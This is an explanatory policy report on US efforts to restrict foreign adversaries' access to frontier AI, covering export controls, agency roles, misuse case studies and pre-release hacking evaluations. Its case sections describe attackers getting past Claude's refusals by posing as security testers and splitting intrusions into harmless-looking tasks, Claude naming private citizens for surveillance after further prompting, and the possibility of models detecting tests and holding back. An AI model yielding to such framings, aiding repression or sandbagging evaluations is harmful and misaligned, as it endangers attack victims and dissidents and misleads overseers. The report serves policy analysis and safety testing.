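# Limiting foreign adversaries' use of frontier AI: what a government testing agency can do

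## What it means to restrict an adversary's access to AI, and which agencies are involved

The United States government wants to keep a few foreign states, chiefly China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, from using the most capable American artificial intelligence (AI) models. In June 2026 it applied export controls to two named models, and even to their use over the internet. Export controls prohibit sending certain technology abroad without a government licence. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), called the step unprecedented. The government has also begun to involve the public bodies that test AI models, above all the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Department of Commerce.

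The main worry is hacking. In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos model to vetted organisations because the model could find and exploit software flaws on its own. About 50 partners, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, used it to find more than 10,000 serious, previously unknown flaws, according to R&D World (2026). An attacker who finds such flaws before defenders repair them can use them to break in. When the Commerce Department restricted Mythos and a related model, Fable, that June, the stated fear was that Chinese or Russian intelligence services would use them for cyberattacks, as Global Government Forum reported in *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026).

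### Models, weights and the four routes to them

A frontier AI model is a program built around a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, the developer's computers adjust the weights repeatedly until the model's output becomes useful. Nearly everything the model can do depends on the weights, which are stored as a file. Anyone with a copy of that file and enough computing hardware can run the model without the developer's involvement, and can train it further, for instance until it stops refusing dangerous requests.

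A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Which models qualify changes quickly. R&D World cites a tracker that put the median gap between one leading developer's frontier releases at 49 days in the first part of 2026, down from about 170 days in 2023. A restriction that names a specific model can therefore be outdated within months.

Most people use these models through hosted access. The weights stay on a server belonging to the developer or a cloud company, and the user sends requests through an app or a programming interface, which lets other software send requests. The operator of the service can refuse requests, record them and close accounts. Export law fits this arrangement awkwardly because it was developed for things that cross a border, and a foreign user of a hosted model receives only its answers. In *Commerce Eased Its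 Block on Anthropic's Mythos but Major Questions Remain*, Tech Policy Press contrasted frontier models with software that a buyer can download, copy and transfer.

Some developers publish their models' weights, which anybody can then download. In about three weeks of April 2026, Google released Gemma 4, and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek released Qwen3.6-27B and V4, all open-weight models. After publication, nobody can recall the model, and the developer has no account to close and no way to know whether a given copy is running in a hospital or a military intelligence office. American rules also have little effect on weights that a Chinese company has published itself, so an adversary may already have a fair part of the capability that a restriction is supposed to deny it.

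Distillation copies a model's abilities without copying its weights. A company sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, which gives the new model some of the original's abilities for less than it would cost to develop them from scratch. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but it becomes a problem for them when a rival does it without permission. The rival usually needs hosted access, so preventing distillation depends partly on controlling who gets an account, but a single question asked for this purpose can look exactly like one from an ordinary customer.

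The remaining route is theft, in which an intruder or a disloyal employee copies the weights from the developer's machines and gets the whole model, free of the developer's control. Securing laboratories and data centres helps against theft, but refusing every customer in China or requiring export licences would not, because a thief bypasses both. Members of the House Select Committee on China have proposed that the National Security Agency write a playbook on the weak points of AI developers and their data centres, as ExecutiveGov reported in *House Bill to Address AI Security Vulnerabilities to Safeguard American Innovation*. In a national security memorandum of 5 June 2026, President Trump told defence, energy and intelligence chiefs to work with industry on securing data centres and advanced AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*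 (2026).

### Three aims that pull apart

People who agree that an adversary should not have a model may want to restrict it for different reasons. Some want to prevent harmful uses, such as an attack on a power grid. Others want to preserve the American lead in AI, and with it an economic and military advantage. Some want to protect the property of the companies that paid for training it.

Official texts tend to combine these aims. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), a bill to give the testing agency a statutory basis, has clauses on reducing misuse, continued US leadership and "model extraction", which means copying a model by querying it. Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 covers both defence against cyberattack and the protection of intellectual property from theft by adversaries.

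Suppose a shipping company in Shanghai asks an American developer for an account so that its engineers can write warehouse software. An official who cares only about harmful use would probably approve the account, with the usual refusals and monitoring, and would worry far more about a criminal using a false name in a friendly country. An official who wants to preserve the US lead would ask how much the software helps Chinese industry, and might refuse even a harmless customer. But that official might also approve the account, because the fees would go to an American developer and a refusal would send the company to DeepSeek. The developer's own lawyer, concerned with protecting the developer's property, would not object to the warehouse software, but would forbid the customer to train a model on the answers and would watch for suspiciously large numbers of questions.

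The aim also determines what a testing agency has to find out. To help prevent harm, it must find out what a model lets an attacker do that the attacker could not do before. To help preserve the US lead, it must compare US models with the best Chinese ones. To help protect intellectual property, it must test how well a developer's defences against copying work. A single test will rarely do all three. A finding that a model is "dangerous", for example, does not show how it compares with Chinese models or how well it is protected from copying.

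### Who counts as a foreign adversary

US law has no single list of foreign adversaries. H.R. 9363 takes its list from a military purchasing law, *Title 10—Armed Forces § 4872* of the U.S. Code, which bars the Pentagon from buying certain magnets, tungsten and tantalum from four "covered nations": North Korea, China, Russia and Iran.

The Secretary of Commerce keeps a longer list for rules on foreign information technology. In August 2026, *Determination of foreign adversaries* in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, had six entries: the same four countries, with Hong Kong and Macau expressly included in China, plus Cuba and the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro. The eCFR's *Determination of countries of concern*, part of a Justice Department rule on sensitive personal data, lists Venezuela itself instead of Maduro. Both departments wrote that their lists apply only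 to those rules. A Cuban ministry is therefore a foreign adversary under the Commerce Department's technology rules but would not be one under the testing bill. Executive Order 14409 refers to "adversaries" but does not list any.

A rule must name the countries it covers and define what ties a person or company to one of them. Naming the countries is easier than defining the tie, which three phrases do in different ways.

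H.R. 9363 lets an AI developer sign a voluntary testing agreement if it is not "located in" a foreign adversary. The phrase refers to place, but the bill does not define it, so it is unclear how to treat a Chinese company's laboratory in California.

Whether a company is "controlled by" an adversary country can depend on who owns it as well as where it is based. In a statute on the sale of personal data, available from the government's publishing service govinfo, the term covers foreign persons domiciled or headquartered in an adversary country, entities in which such persons hold at least 20 percent, and anyone subject to their direction or control. Another statute, reproduced by CounselStack, sets the ownership threshold at 50 percent.

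The term "national of" a country covers its citizens wherever they are. U.S. export law uses it in the deemed export rule, which treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country.

The differences affect ordinary people and firms. A Chinese engineer on a work visa in Boston is a national of an adversary country but is not located in one. The reverse is true of an American manager in Shanghai. A software firm in Singapore with a 30 percent shareholder headquartered in Beijing is not located in China, but it is under adversary control by the 20 percent test. That stake alone would not meet a 50 percent test.

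In June 2026 the Commerce Department went beyond all of these. Its letter to Anthropic, as the law firm Mayer Brown describes it, required a licence before any foreign person anywhere could have access to Mythos or Fable, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut off both models for every customer, including Americans, as Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised companies to consider whether they now need internal controls to establish the nationality of their AI users. An online service can roughly estimate a customer's location from the internet connection, but it can't determine citizenship that way, so a company that has never asked for passports can't quickly sort its users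 by nationality.

### Who tests, who licenses, who holds the accounts

The testing agency began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, which grew out of President Biden's executive order on AI. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI. The new name dropped the word "safety", as MeriTalk noted in *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. The agency stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory.

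The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* set out several tasks for CAISI. It was to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may endanger national security, with an emphasis on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Two tasks explicitly concerned adversaries. The first was to assess the capabilities of US and adversary AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition. The second was to look for security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" arising from the use of adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden ways for an outsider to access or control a system.

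Both tasks are about AI that adversaries build. The list does not include adversaries' use of American AI, which the 2026 restrictions are meant to prevent. CAISI's work is still relevant to those restrictions, because officials would struggle to decide which American models to withhold without knowing what those models can do and how far behind the Chinese ones are, but the agency came to the subject indirectly. In autumn 2026 the federal government adopted the term "super intelligence" for AI, and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) examines the change in terminology. The mission on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page is almost word for word Lutnick's, with "SI" in place of "AI". Most of the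 agency's published work still bears the name CAISI.

CAISI tests models with their developers' permission. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to testing in 2024, and Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI followed in May 2026. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that under the newer agreements the companies supply versions with few or no safeguards, so that testers can also see what a model could do if its safeguards didn't block it. The testing group also draws on staff from the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security.

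The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), another part of the Commerce Department, administers export controls. It decides which technology needs a licence and for whom, and it grants or refuses applications. It can also impose a requirement on a single company by letter, as it did with the June controls on Anthropic.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence service, contributes classified knowledge of how states attack computer networks. Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the NSA's director determine whether a model's hacking ability passes a classified threshold. NIST consults on the design of that process but has no named role in the determination.

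Developers and cloud companies, not government agencies, run the accounts that customers use to reach hosted models. They hold each customer's name, payment details and record of requests, and only they can block a user within minutes. Any government restriction on hosted access works through these companies, so it can be no more precise than what they know about their customers.

In the United States, the power to test a model and the power to deny someone access to it belong to different bodies. If CAISI finds that a model can write working attacks on banks, that finding alone doesn't require anyone to act. H.R. 9363 would not change this, since it expressly gives the agency's director no regulatory, rulemaking or enforcement authority. BIS can act without waiting for a test. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the June controls had gone through no interagency review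 and had needed none, according to S&P Global (2026). Because CAISI and BIS belong to the same department, his answer doesn't rule out that someone consulted CAISI informally, but it does show that BIS did not have to consult the NSA or any other department with relevant expertise.

The same division explains why the Commerce Department's demand for a licence on 12 June 2026 did not contradict the order Trump had issued on 2 June. A clause in the order bars reading its section on frontier models as authority for mandatory licensing, but the clause limits only what that section creates. Another provision preserves the powers that agencies already have by law, including export control.

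### Main events of 2025 and 2026

- 20 January 2025: Trump revokes Biden's executive order on AI.
- 3 June 2025: Lutnick turns the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI.
- April 2026: Anthropic and OpenAI confine their strongest hacking models to approved partners.
- April 2026: CAISI evaluates DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, according to NIST.
- 5 May 2026: CAISI announces the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, a date given in Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*.
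- 2 June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- 12 June 2026: The Commerce Department requires a licence for foreign access to Mythos and Fable.
- 18 June 2026: Representative Obernolte and four colleagues introduce H.R. 9363, the U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026).
- June 2026: Officials tell CAISI to stop publishing its reviews, according to press accounts summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*; Senator Budd's office (2026) releases a letter about the reports.
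- 26 June 2026: The Commerce Department lets listed organisations use Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).
- 26 June 2026: OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.
- 30 June 2026: The Commerce Department withdraws the licence requirement, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).
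- 23 July 2026: CAISI and its British counterpart publish findings on a Chinese model in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).
- Early August 2026: The White House completes its voluntary testing framework, as reported by Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*.
- 10 September 2026: The framework is still unpublished, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).
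- Late September 2026: Trump announces a voluntary safety pact and renames AI "Super Intelligence", according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).
- By 28 October 2026: CAISI has become CAISSI, the name used in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

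## Deciding which foreign uses are worth preventing

Before anyone tests a model or drafts a rule, the government has to decide which foreign uses are harmful enough to justify the effort of stopping them. This requires a threat assessment that identifies an actor, describes what the actor would do with an American model, and estimates how much the model adds to what the actor could do without it. The estimate is the most difficult step, and much of the argument over restricting AI depends on it.

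### Added capability, or uplift

People who study misuse call this added capability "uplift". Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026, defines uplift as the harm an actor causes with AI beyond what the same actor would cause without it. Anthropic looks for uplift in an operation's speed, scale and depth.

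The government can take away only American models, though, so a decision about denial should compare them with whatever the actor would use instead, rather than with no AI. To take invented figures, suppose a hacking group can search 10 networks a week by hand, 90 with a free Chinese model and 100 with an American one. AI has multiplied the group's reach by ten, but losing the American model would reduce that reach by only a tenth. If the group could search only 20 with the free model, it would lose 80 networks a week, and denial would look far more attractive. Real case reports rarely include an estimate of how much the actor could do with the alternative model, which is the figure that matters most.

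Uplift also depends on who is using the model. A beginner gains more from it than an intelligence service that employs good hackers, but the service may still be the greater danger because it uses even a small improvement against ministries and power stations. Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), traced three-quarters of the attacks on the country's critical infrastructure in one year to hostile states, according to Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months*. The NCSC had already warned that actors linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were using language models to research targets, evade detection, process stolen data and look for software flaws, according to Newswav's *China and Russia posing ‘significant threat’ to UK in cyberspace, NCSC warns*.

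### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group was using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into organisations' networks. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group was sponsored by the Chinese state. It targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

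The operators chose a target, and their software divided the attack into small jobs, such as scanning a server or checking whether a stolen password worked. It gave each job to a copy of Claude. Each job looked like routine technical work to Claude, and the operators told it they worked for security firms and were testing a client's defences. The operators stepped in at a few points to approve the move from scanning to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords and the choice of data to take. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

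Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. It inferred this from the pattern of requests, which at the peak arrived several times a second, faster than anyone could type. The figure measures labour and is weak evidence of results. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check everything. Most of the tools were ordinary open-source programs for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Claude's main contribution was running those tools against many targets at once. An intelligence service with enough staff could have done the same by hand, more slowly and at greater expense.

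The attack was eventually detected because of how long it lasted. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them. It also warned victims and the authorities.

Outsiders could check very little of this. Anthropic named no victims, gave no reasons for attributing the group to the Chinese state, and published none of the technical traces that other defenders could have looked for in their own systems. After the company's 2026 report, The National (2026) quoted an X user who similarly objected that its claims could not be verified. That objection is weaker for the 2026 report, which includes internet addresses, domains and malware names. Outside investigators had also documented parts of what the report describes. For example, Microsoft had published a study of the hotel Wi-Fi attack it describes two months earlier.

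Anthropic also sees only the misuse of its own models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid being watched, in which case Anthropic's cases understate what the most capable groups are doing.

### State services, contractors, criminals and ordinary users

Apart from one case of illicit distillation, none of the misuse in Anthropic's 2026 report involved Fable or Mythos, the two models that the Commerce Department restricted that June. The attackers used the company's weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which the June controls did not cover. The limits on access to Mythos and the safeguards on both restricted models may have worked. The two models may also have been too new for much abuse to have come to light.

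Some of the users were state intelligence services. A group whose methods matched those of Midnight Blizzard, a known Russian espionage group, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. Its AI agents kept checking whether security products recognised its malware and, if so, rewrote it until they no longer did. This took away much of the time that defenders normally gain when they learn to detect a tool. Without American models, the group would probably have slowed down but would not have stopped, because a service like this has people who can write malware themselves.

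Police and security bureaus used Claude for different work. One Chinese state security bureau wrote a manual on using AI in surveillance and asked Claude for the gathering point and route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. In a related case, Claude refused to write a report on "stability maintenance", the Chinese term for suppressing unrest, but after further prompting it named ten private citizens for the authorities to "control". In Iran, two linked units ran 16 accounts. One of them claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. It used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and identify 39 opposition accounts.

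Most of this surveillance consists of reading, translating and sorting text, which a good open-weight model can also do. Denying access to frontier models would therefore protect dissidents only a little, although a developer may have good reason to refuse to take part in repression even when others will provide the help. The threshold in Executive Order 14409 would not catch these uses, because it measures hacking ability.

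State-linked companies and contractors are harder to identify. Anthropic found a Chinese-speaking user trying to recruit informants among people with access to Uyghur armed units in Syria. The user apparently knew no Arabic, and Claude wrote the messages in Syrian dialect and translated the replies as they came in. Anthropic judged, with low confidence, that the user was a contractor for Chinese state security and not an officer.

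A group in Changsha, China, was even more ambiguous. At least two of its members were undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for a hacking job at a Chinese security company. The group targeted about 50 organisations, and in a single month one of its automated workflows found more than a dozen possible zero-days, which are flaws the manufacturer does not yet know about. Denying the group access to the best models could make a real difference, because it has no large staff to fall back on and those models have kept an advantage in work such as finding new flaws. But a ban on state-owned companies would not cover the two students, and extending it to all Chinese nationals would also block a great many harmless people.

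Criminals mostly ignore rules on nationality. Several groups in the Anthropic report used stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use somebody's paid account. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks, and a lone French-speaking activist hacked European political parties for a month using only stolen keys. In such cases the developer sees a legitimate customer, possibly an American one, so checking the customer's citizenship would not stop the misuse. Limiting a model to a small group of users can be more effective. A Russian-speaking group that attacked about 30 AI companies in four days tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed.

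A ban by country can easily keep out ordinary users, such as students, programmers and small firms, while letting in security agencies. Anthropic already has a policy on which regions it serves, and it banned the Iranian units partly for breaking it, but they had been using Claude anyway. Operators of propaganda campaigns in the same report hid behind virtual private networks (VPNs), foreign phone numbers and intermediaries. A security bureau with a budget can arrange all this, but a programmer in Tehran who wants help with a website may find it too expensive or too risky.

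### The attacks of autumn 2026

As late as September 2026, it was unclear whether AI had increased the number of cyberattacks. In June, the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had warned that frontier AI could transform hacking within months. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that nobody had observed a corresponding rise in attacks by 22 September.

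The rise was beginning at about that time. The tool that drew the most attention was ARTEX, a free program that a Chinese engineer had published in August. It lets almost any language model hack automatically. The operator states a goal in plain words, and AI agents carry out the steps. On 13 November the FBI warned that some intrusions had gone from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours. The bureau linked ARTEX to the theft of about 67,000 people's personal data from South Korean financial institutions, according to Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026). The engineer withdrew the program in October, but copies and a commercial version stayed in circulation.

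ARTEX can run on Claude or on OpenAI's GPT, but when analysts examined copies that attackers controlled, they found mostly Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's Flash family. The FBI said these models are capable and cheap and show no visible guardrails when the user presents an attack as a penetration test (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*). Both criminals and states used ARTEX. Microsoft found Chinese state-backed hackers using it in an attack on the software company ConnectWise. This evidence comes close to supplying the missing middle figure, because attackers who could plug in an American model often chose a Chinese one and still got into banks. The sample may lean towards careless attackers, since a skilled service would try to hide its servers from analysts.

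On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), it attributed the lower cost of attacking to hacking frameworks such as ARTEX, together with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell access they have stolen or obtained in breach of the developer's terms. American developers can reduce this resale by policing their accounts better, but they can't do anything about the open models. The NCSC added that the attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness and that ordinary good security would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

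On 5 December the FBI widened its warning from ARTEX to automated attacks in general. According to the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), such campaigns had been hitting critical infrastructure around the world, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) notes that the FBI identified no culprits. The warning therefore shows that the problem is serious, but not how much of it comes from foreign states or from American models.

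### The case for denial

On 11 June 2026, the day before the Commerce Department restricted Mythos and Fable, David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, made the strategic argument to the Senate Banking Committee. His written testimony, *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026), starts with how AI increases a government's power. Tracking and coercing individuals once took enormous staffs, but AI lets a state do it to anyone, using voice recordings, purchases, locations and social media. He fears that Beijing will use this power without restraint and then export the system to others.

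He thinks the United States can hold China back because it controls computing power, the scarcest ingredient in AI. Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as the best from China's Huawei. He cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 1 to 2 percent as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Chinese AI executives complain of shortages.

Feith also answers the objection that controls push China to seek self-reliance. He notes that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles without comparable American controls, so its drive must have other causes. He argues that controls deny China time, tools, know-how and scale, and that lifting them would only help it become self-reliant. He rejects market share in China as a measure of success because chips sold there help Chinese firms train better models and sell them to the rest of the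 world.

The Iranian and Chinese surveillance cases support Feith's fear about personal power. One Chinese office that monitored religious groups used AI to do work that had previously taken many teams of analysts. But Feith wants to deny China chips, rented computing power, chipmaking machines and stolen model capabilities, not paid accounts with American chatbots. His argument does not apply very well to those accounts, because a hacker who loses access to Claude can download DeepSeek the same day, while a company that cannot buy advanced chips has no free substitute.

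The two kinds of denial affect each other. Losing access to American models hurts more if chip controls keep Chinese models well behind, and less if smugglers get around the controls. By Feith's own account, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power through 2025.

### The case against denial

Opponents reply that hostile states will get comparable tools anyway. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, judges that open-weight models are now extremely useful for many hacking tasks. It cites an independent evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi 2.5 performed competitively with the leading American models on structured security tasks but was worse at finding and exploiting new flaws. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, estimates that open models take four to seven months to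 match closed ones in hacking.

The autumn attacks support this view for routine intrusions. They support it less for new flaws, because the attackers exploited old ones. In an earlier forecast, the NCSC expected the most significant AI development in hacking to come from research into vulnerabilities and ways to exploit them. A lead of a few months has some value there if defenders use the time to find and repair the flaws first.

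Another argument against denying access is that foreign dependence on American services is useful to Washington, because the companies can monitor use of the models they host and cut it off. Anthropic's investigators, for example, could read a Chinese bureau's instructions for surveillance and follow the Russian group's theft of drone technology, and they learned which organisations to warn. If the same people had run an open model on their own machines, no American company would have seen any of this.

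The investigators gained that visibility while people were already being hurt. It also depends on a company noticing the misuse, which it may not do. Anthropic admits that in one of the Chinese cases, Claude complied across many sessions without any intervention. Cutting a user off can also come too late. A consultant used Claude to build a system for Mali's intelligence service that monitors some 25 million SIM cards, and the system kept running after the ban because it used AI models on the service's own computers.

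There is much less evidence of influence. The threat of losing access did not change what a government did in any of these cases. Beijing also seems wary of giving Washington that influence. The United States agreed to sell China the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, but none had arrived by April 2026. Feith suggests that some Chinese officials may have wanted to make their companies rely on Huawei instead.

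On this evidence, denying access is most worthwhile when a state service or its contractors want the newest models to find unknown flaws, and only as long as open models cannot do the same work. Denying access to a whole country gains little against translation, propaganda and routine break-ins. For those uses, it is better to investigate suspicious accounts and ban them one by one, because investigators at least learn whom to warn.

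## Testing a model before release

Someone has to test a new model, preferably before anyone outside the company can use it, to learn whether it finds unknown software flaws well enough to justify withholding it. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created a procedure for such testing. The order is public, but the tests and the detailed arrangements with developers are secret.

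### The procedure under Executive Order 14409

According to the Federal Register, Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, 60 days to design a classified test of models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework for developers to submit models for testing. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, doubts that CISA can do its share. The agency has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, and the White House has proposed cutting its budget by a further $700 million. If CISA can't contribute much, more of the work will presumably fall to the NSA.

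The test is a benchmark, a fixed set of scored tasks that lets evaluators compare models. Officials choose a threshold, and a model that passes it becomes a "covered frontier model". The benchmark measures only hacking, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but unusually helpful to someone making a pathogen would not be covered, even though biological weapons are among the dangers Lutnick told CAISI to test for.

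A participating developer can ask the government whether a model qualifies while the model is still in development. The NSA's director decides after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and Pentagon officials. Asking early gives everyone more time, but the developer may keep training the model after the NSA has reviewed it, and the order has no rule on when a changed model needs another test.

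The developer of a covered model gives the government access to it for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners". The public may have to wait much longer. While the government has access, it must protect the developer's secrets, including from its own insiders. The Congressional Research Service explains that agencies can use the time to look for ways to use the model for attack and defense.

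An earlier draft gave the agencies 90 days. Trump postponed that version hours before the White House was due to announce the signing, according to CyberScoop (2026). The difference between 90 and 30 days matters because one leading developer was releasing a frontier model every 49 days, by a count R&D World cited. At that pace, a 90-day review would still have been running when the model's successor came out. Even 30 days is a long time, although a developer can do its own final checks during that time.

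Next, the developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, the organisations that receive the model before the public. This lets a bank or a power company, for example, use the model to find and repair flaws in its own software before attackers get a comparable tool. Trump's order also told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get such tools, including covered models where appropriate. It told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with industry, which would confirm reported flaws and decide which repairs are most urgent. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically asked for money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

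The order sets no criteria for choosing partners. It doesn't exclude foreign companies or require partners to check which of their employees are foreign nationals. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners more than a month before officials finished the framework.

The procedure ends once the partners have the model. No official has to approve the public release, and the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. It also has no rule about foreign customers. While only the partners have access, nearly everyone is shut out, including Chinese and Russian users. To keep Chinese and Russian users out for longer, the government has to use export controls or persuade the developer.

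A voluntary procedure may miss dangerous models. The Congressional Research Service notes that a developer can decline to take part, that the definition of a covered model may be narrow, and that the review may be too short to find the risks. Companies also have a reason to decline, since they may face probing questions about how they built and trained the model. But ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models without using this procedure. That gives other developers a strong reason to volunteer, whatever the order says about licensing.

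### What testers do with a model

The NSA's tasks are classified, but evaluators of hacking ability generally use a few kinds of exercise. In a "capture the flag" task, they hide a piece of text in a deliberately flawed program, and the model has to break in to read it. In other tasks, they give the model an old version of real software, with a flaw that was later fixed, and ask it to find the flaw and write a working attack. A cyber range, which is more demanding, is an imitation company network with many machines. The model might start with one stolen password and have to reach the payroll database.

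Testers run each task many times because a model that fails once may succeed on another attempt with the same instructions. If the attempts are independent and each has probability *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that succeeds in 5 percent of attempts would therefore have a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 50. The true figure would probably be lower, since a model tends to repeat its mistakes and real attempts are not fully independent. Still, an attacker doesn't need a reliable model if they can easily try again and can tell when an attack has worked.

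Testers can also miss a capability by running too few trials. If a model fails a task 30 times out of 30, its real success rate could still be nearly 10 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. To rule out a rate of 1 percent, testers would need about 300 failures in a row. Running that many trials is feasible for a five-minute puzzle but much harder for an hours-long attack on a whole network.

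Evaluators also have to draw out everything the model can do, which they call elicitation. They may give it a command line, reverse-engineering tools, more computing time, or several copies of itself to share the work, or train it further on hacking. Refusals would lower the score, so developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*.

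Even thorough testing establishes only the minimum a model can do, because someone else may later get more out of the same model. For example, evaluators who tested a model in July 2026 could not have combined it with ARTEX, which appeared in August. A model may also do worse in a test than in other settings, perhaps because the testers phrased the task badly or because the model detected the test and limited its performance.

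To test the safeguards, the agency needs the version of the model that customers will get. Testers act like dishonest customers, claiming to be doing authorised security work, disguising what they want, or splitting an attack into tasks that each look harmless, as the operators did in the Chinese espionage campaign of September 2025. Useful measurements include how many hours a skilled person needs to get past the model's refusals, whether the same trick works for every request, and how soon the developer's monitoring flags the account.

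If a model stays on the developer's servers, an adversary has to get past its safeguards to misuse it. The safeguards provide little protection if the developer publishes the weights or a thief copies them. A model may therefore be acceptable to release as a hosted service but not as a download.

### When a result justifies limiting foreign use

Passing the NSA's threshold shows that a model is good at hacking, but not how much an adversary would lose without it. To find that out, testers have to give the same tasks to the models an adversary could use instead.

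Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that testers build 20 imitation company networks, and an American model without safeguards takes over 14 of them. If the best open-weight model, given the same tools, takes over 12, denying the American model to an intelligence service makes very little difference. If the open-weight model takes over only three, the case for withholding the American one is much stronger. They should then test the American model with its safeguards on. If they try hard to misuse it and can take over only one network, ordinary hosted access may be safe enough for most foreign customers, but publishing the weights would not be.

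A limit on foreign use makes sense if the fully equipped model can do serious damage that freely available models cannot, and if its safeguards do not reliably prevent that damage. The limit also has to keep the model away from the people who worry the government, which is doubtful when they can use stolen accounts. It should have an end date because open models catch up. The order only partly addresses the first condition. It requires the NSA to measure hacking ability but not to compare it with that of Chinese models, although the NSA may do so anyway.

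A test can go wrong in two directions.

| Error | What happens | Likely causes | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| False pass | Testers miss a dangerous ability | Too few attempts, weak tools, a model that held back | Hostile services get the model on release day, and defenders get no head start. Nobody can recall published weights. |
| False alarm | Testers report a danger that is not real, or that adversaries can already create with other models | Puzzles the model saw in training, test networks that nobody defends, no comparison with open models | Defenders and honest customers wait for a useful tool. Foreign customers turn to Chinese models. |

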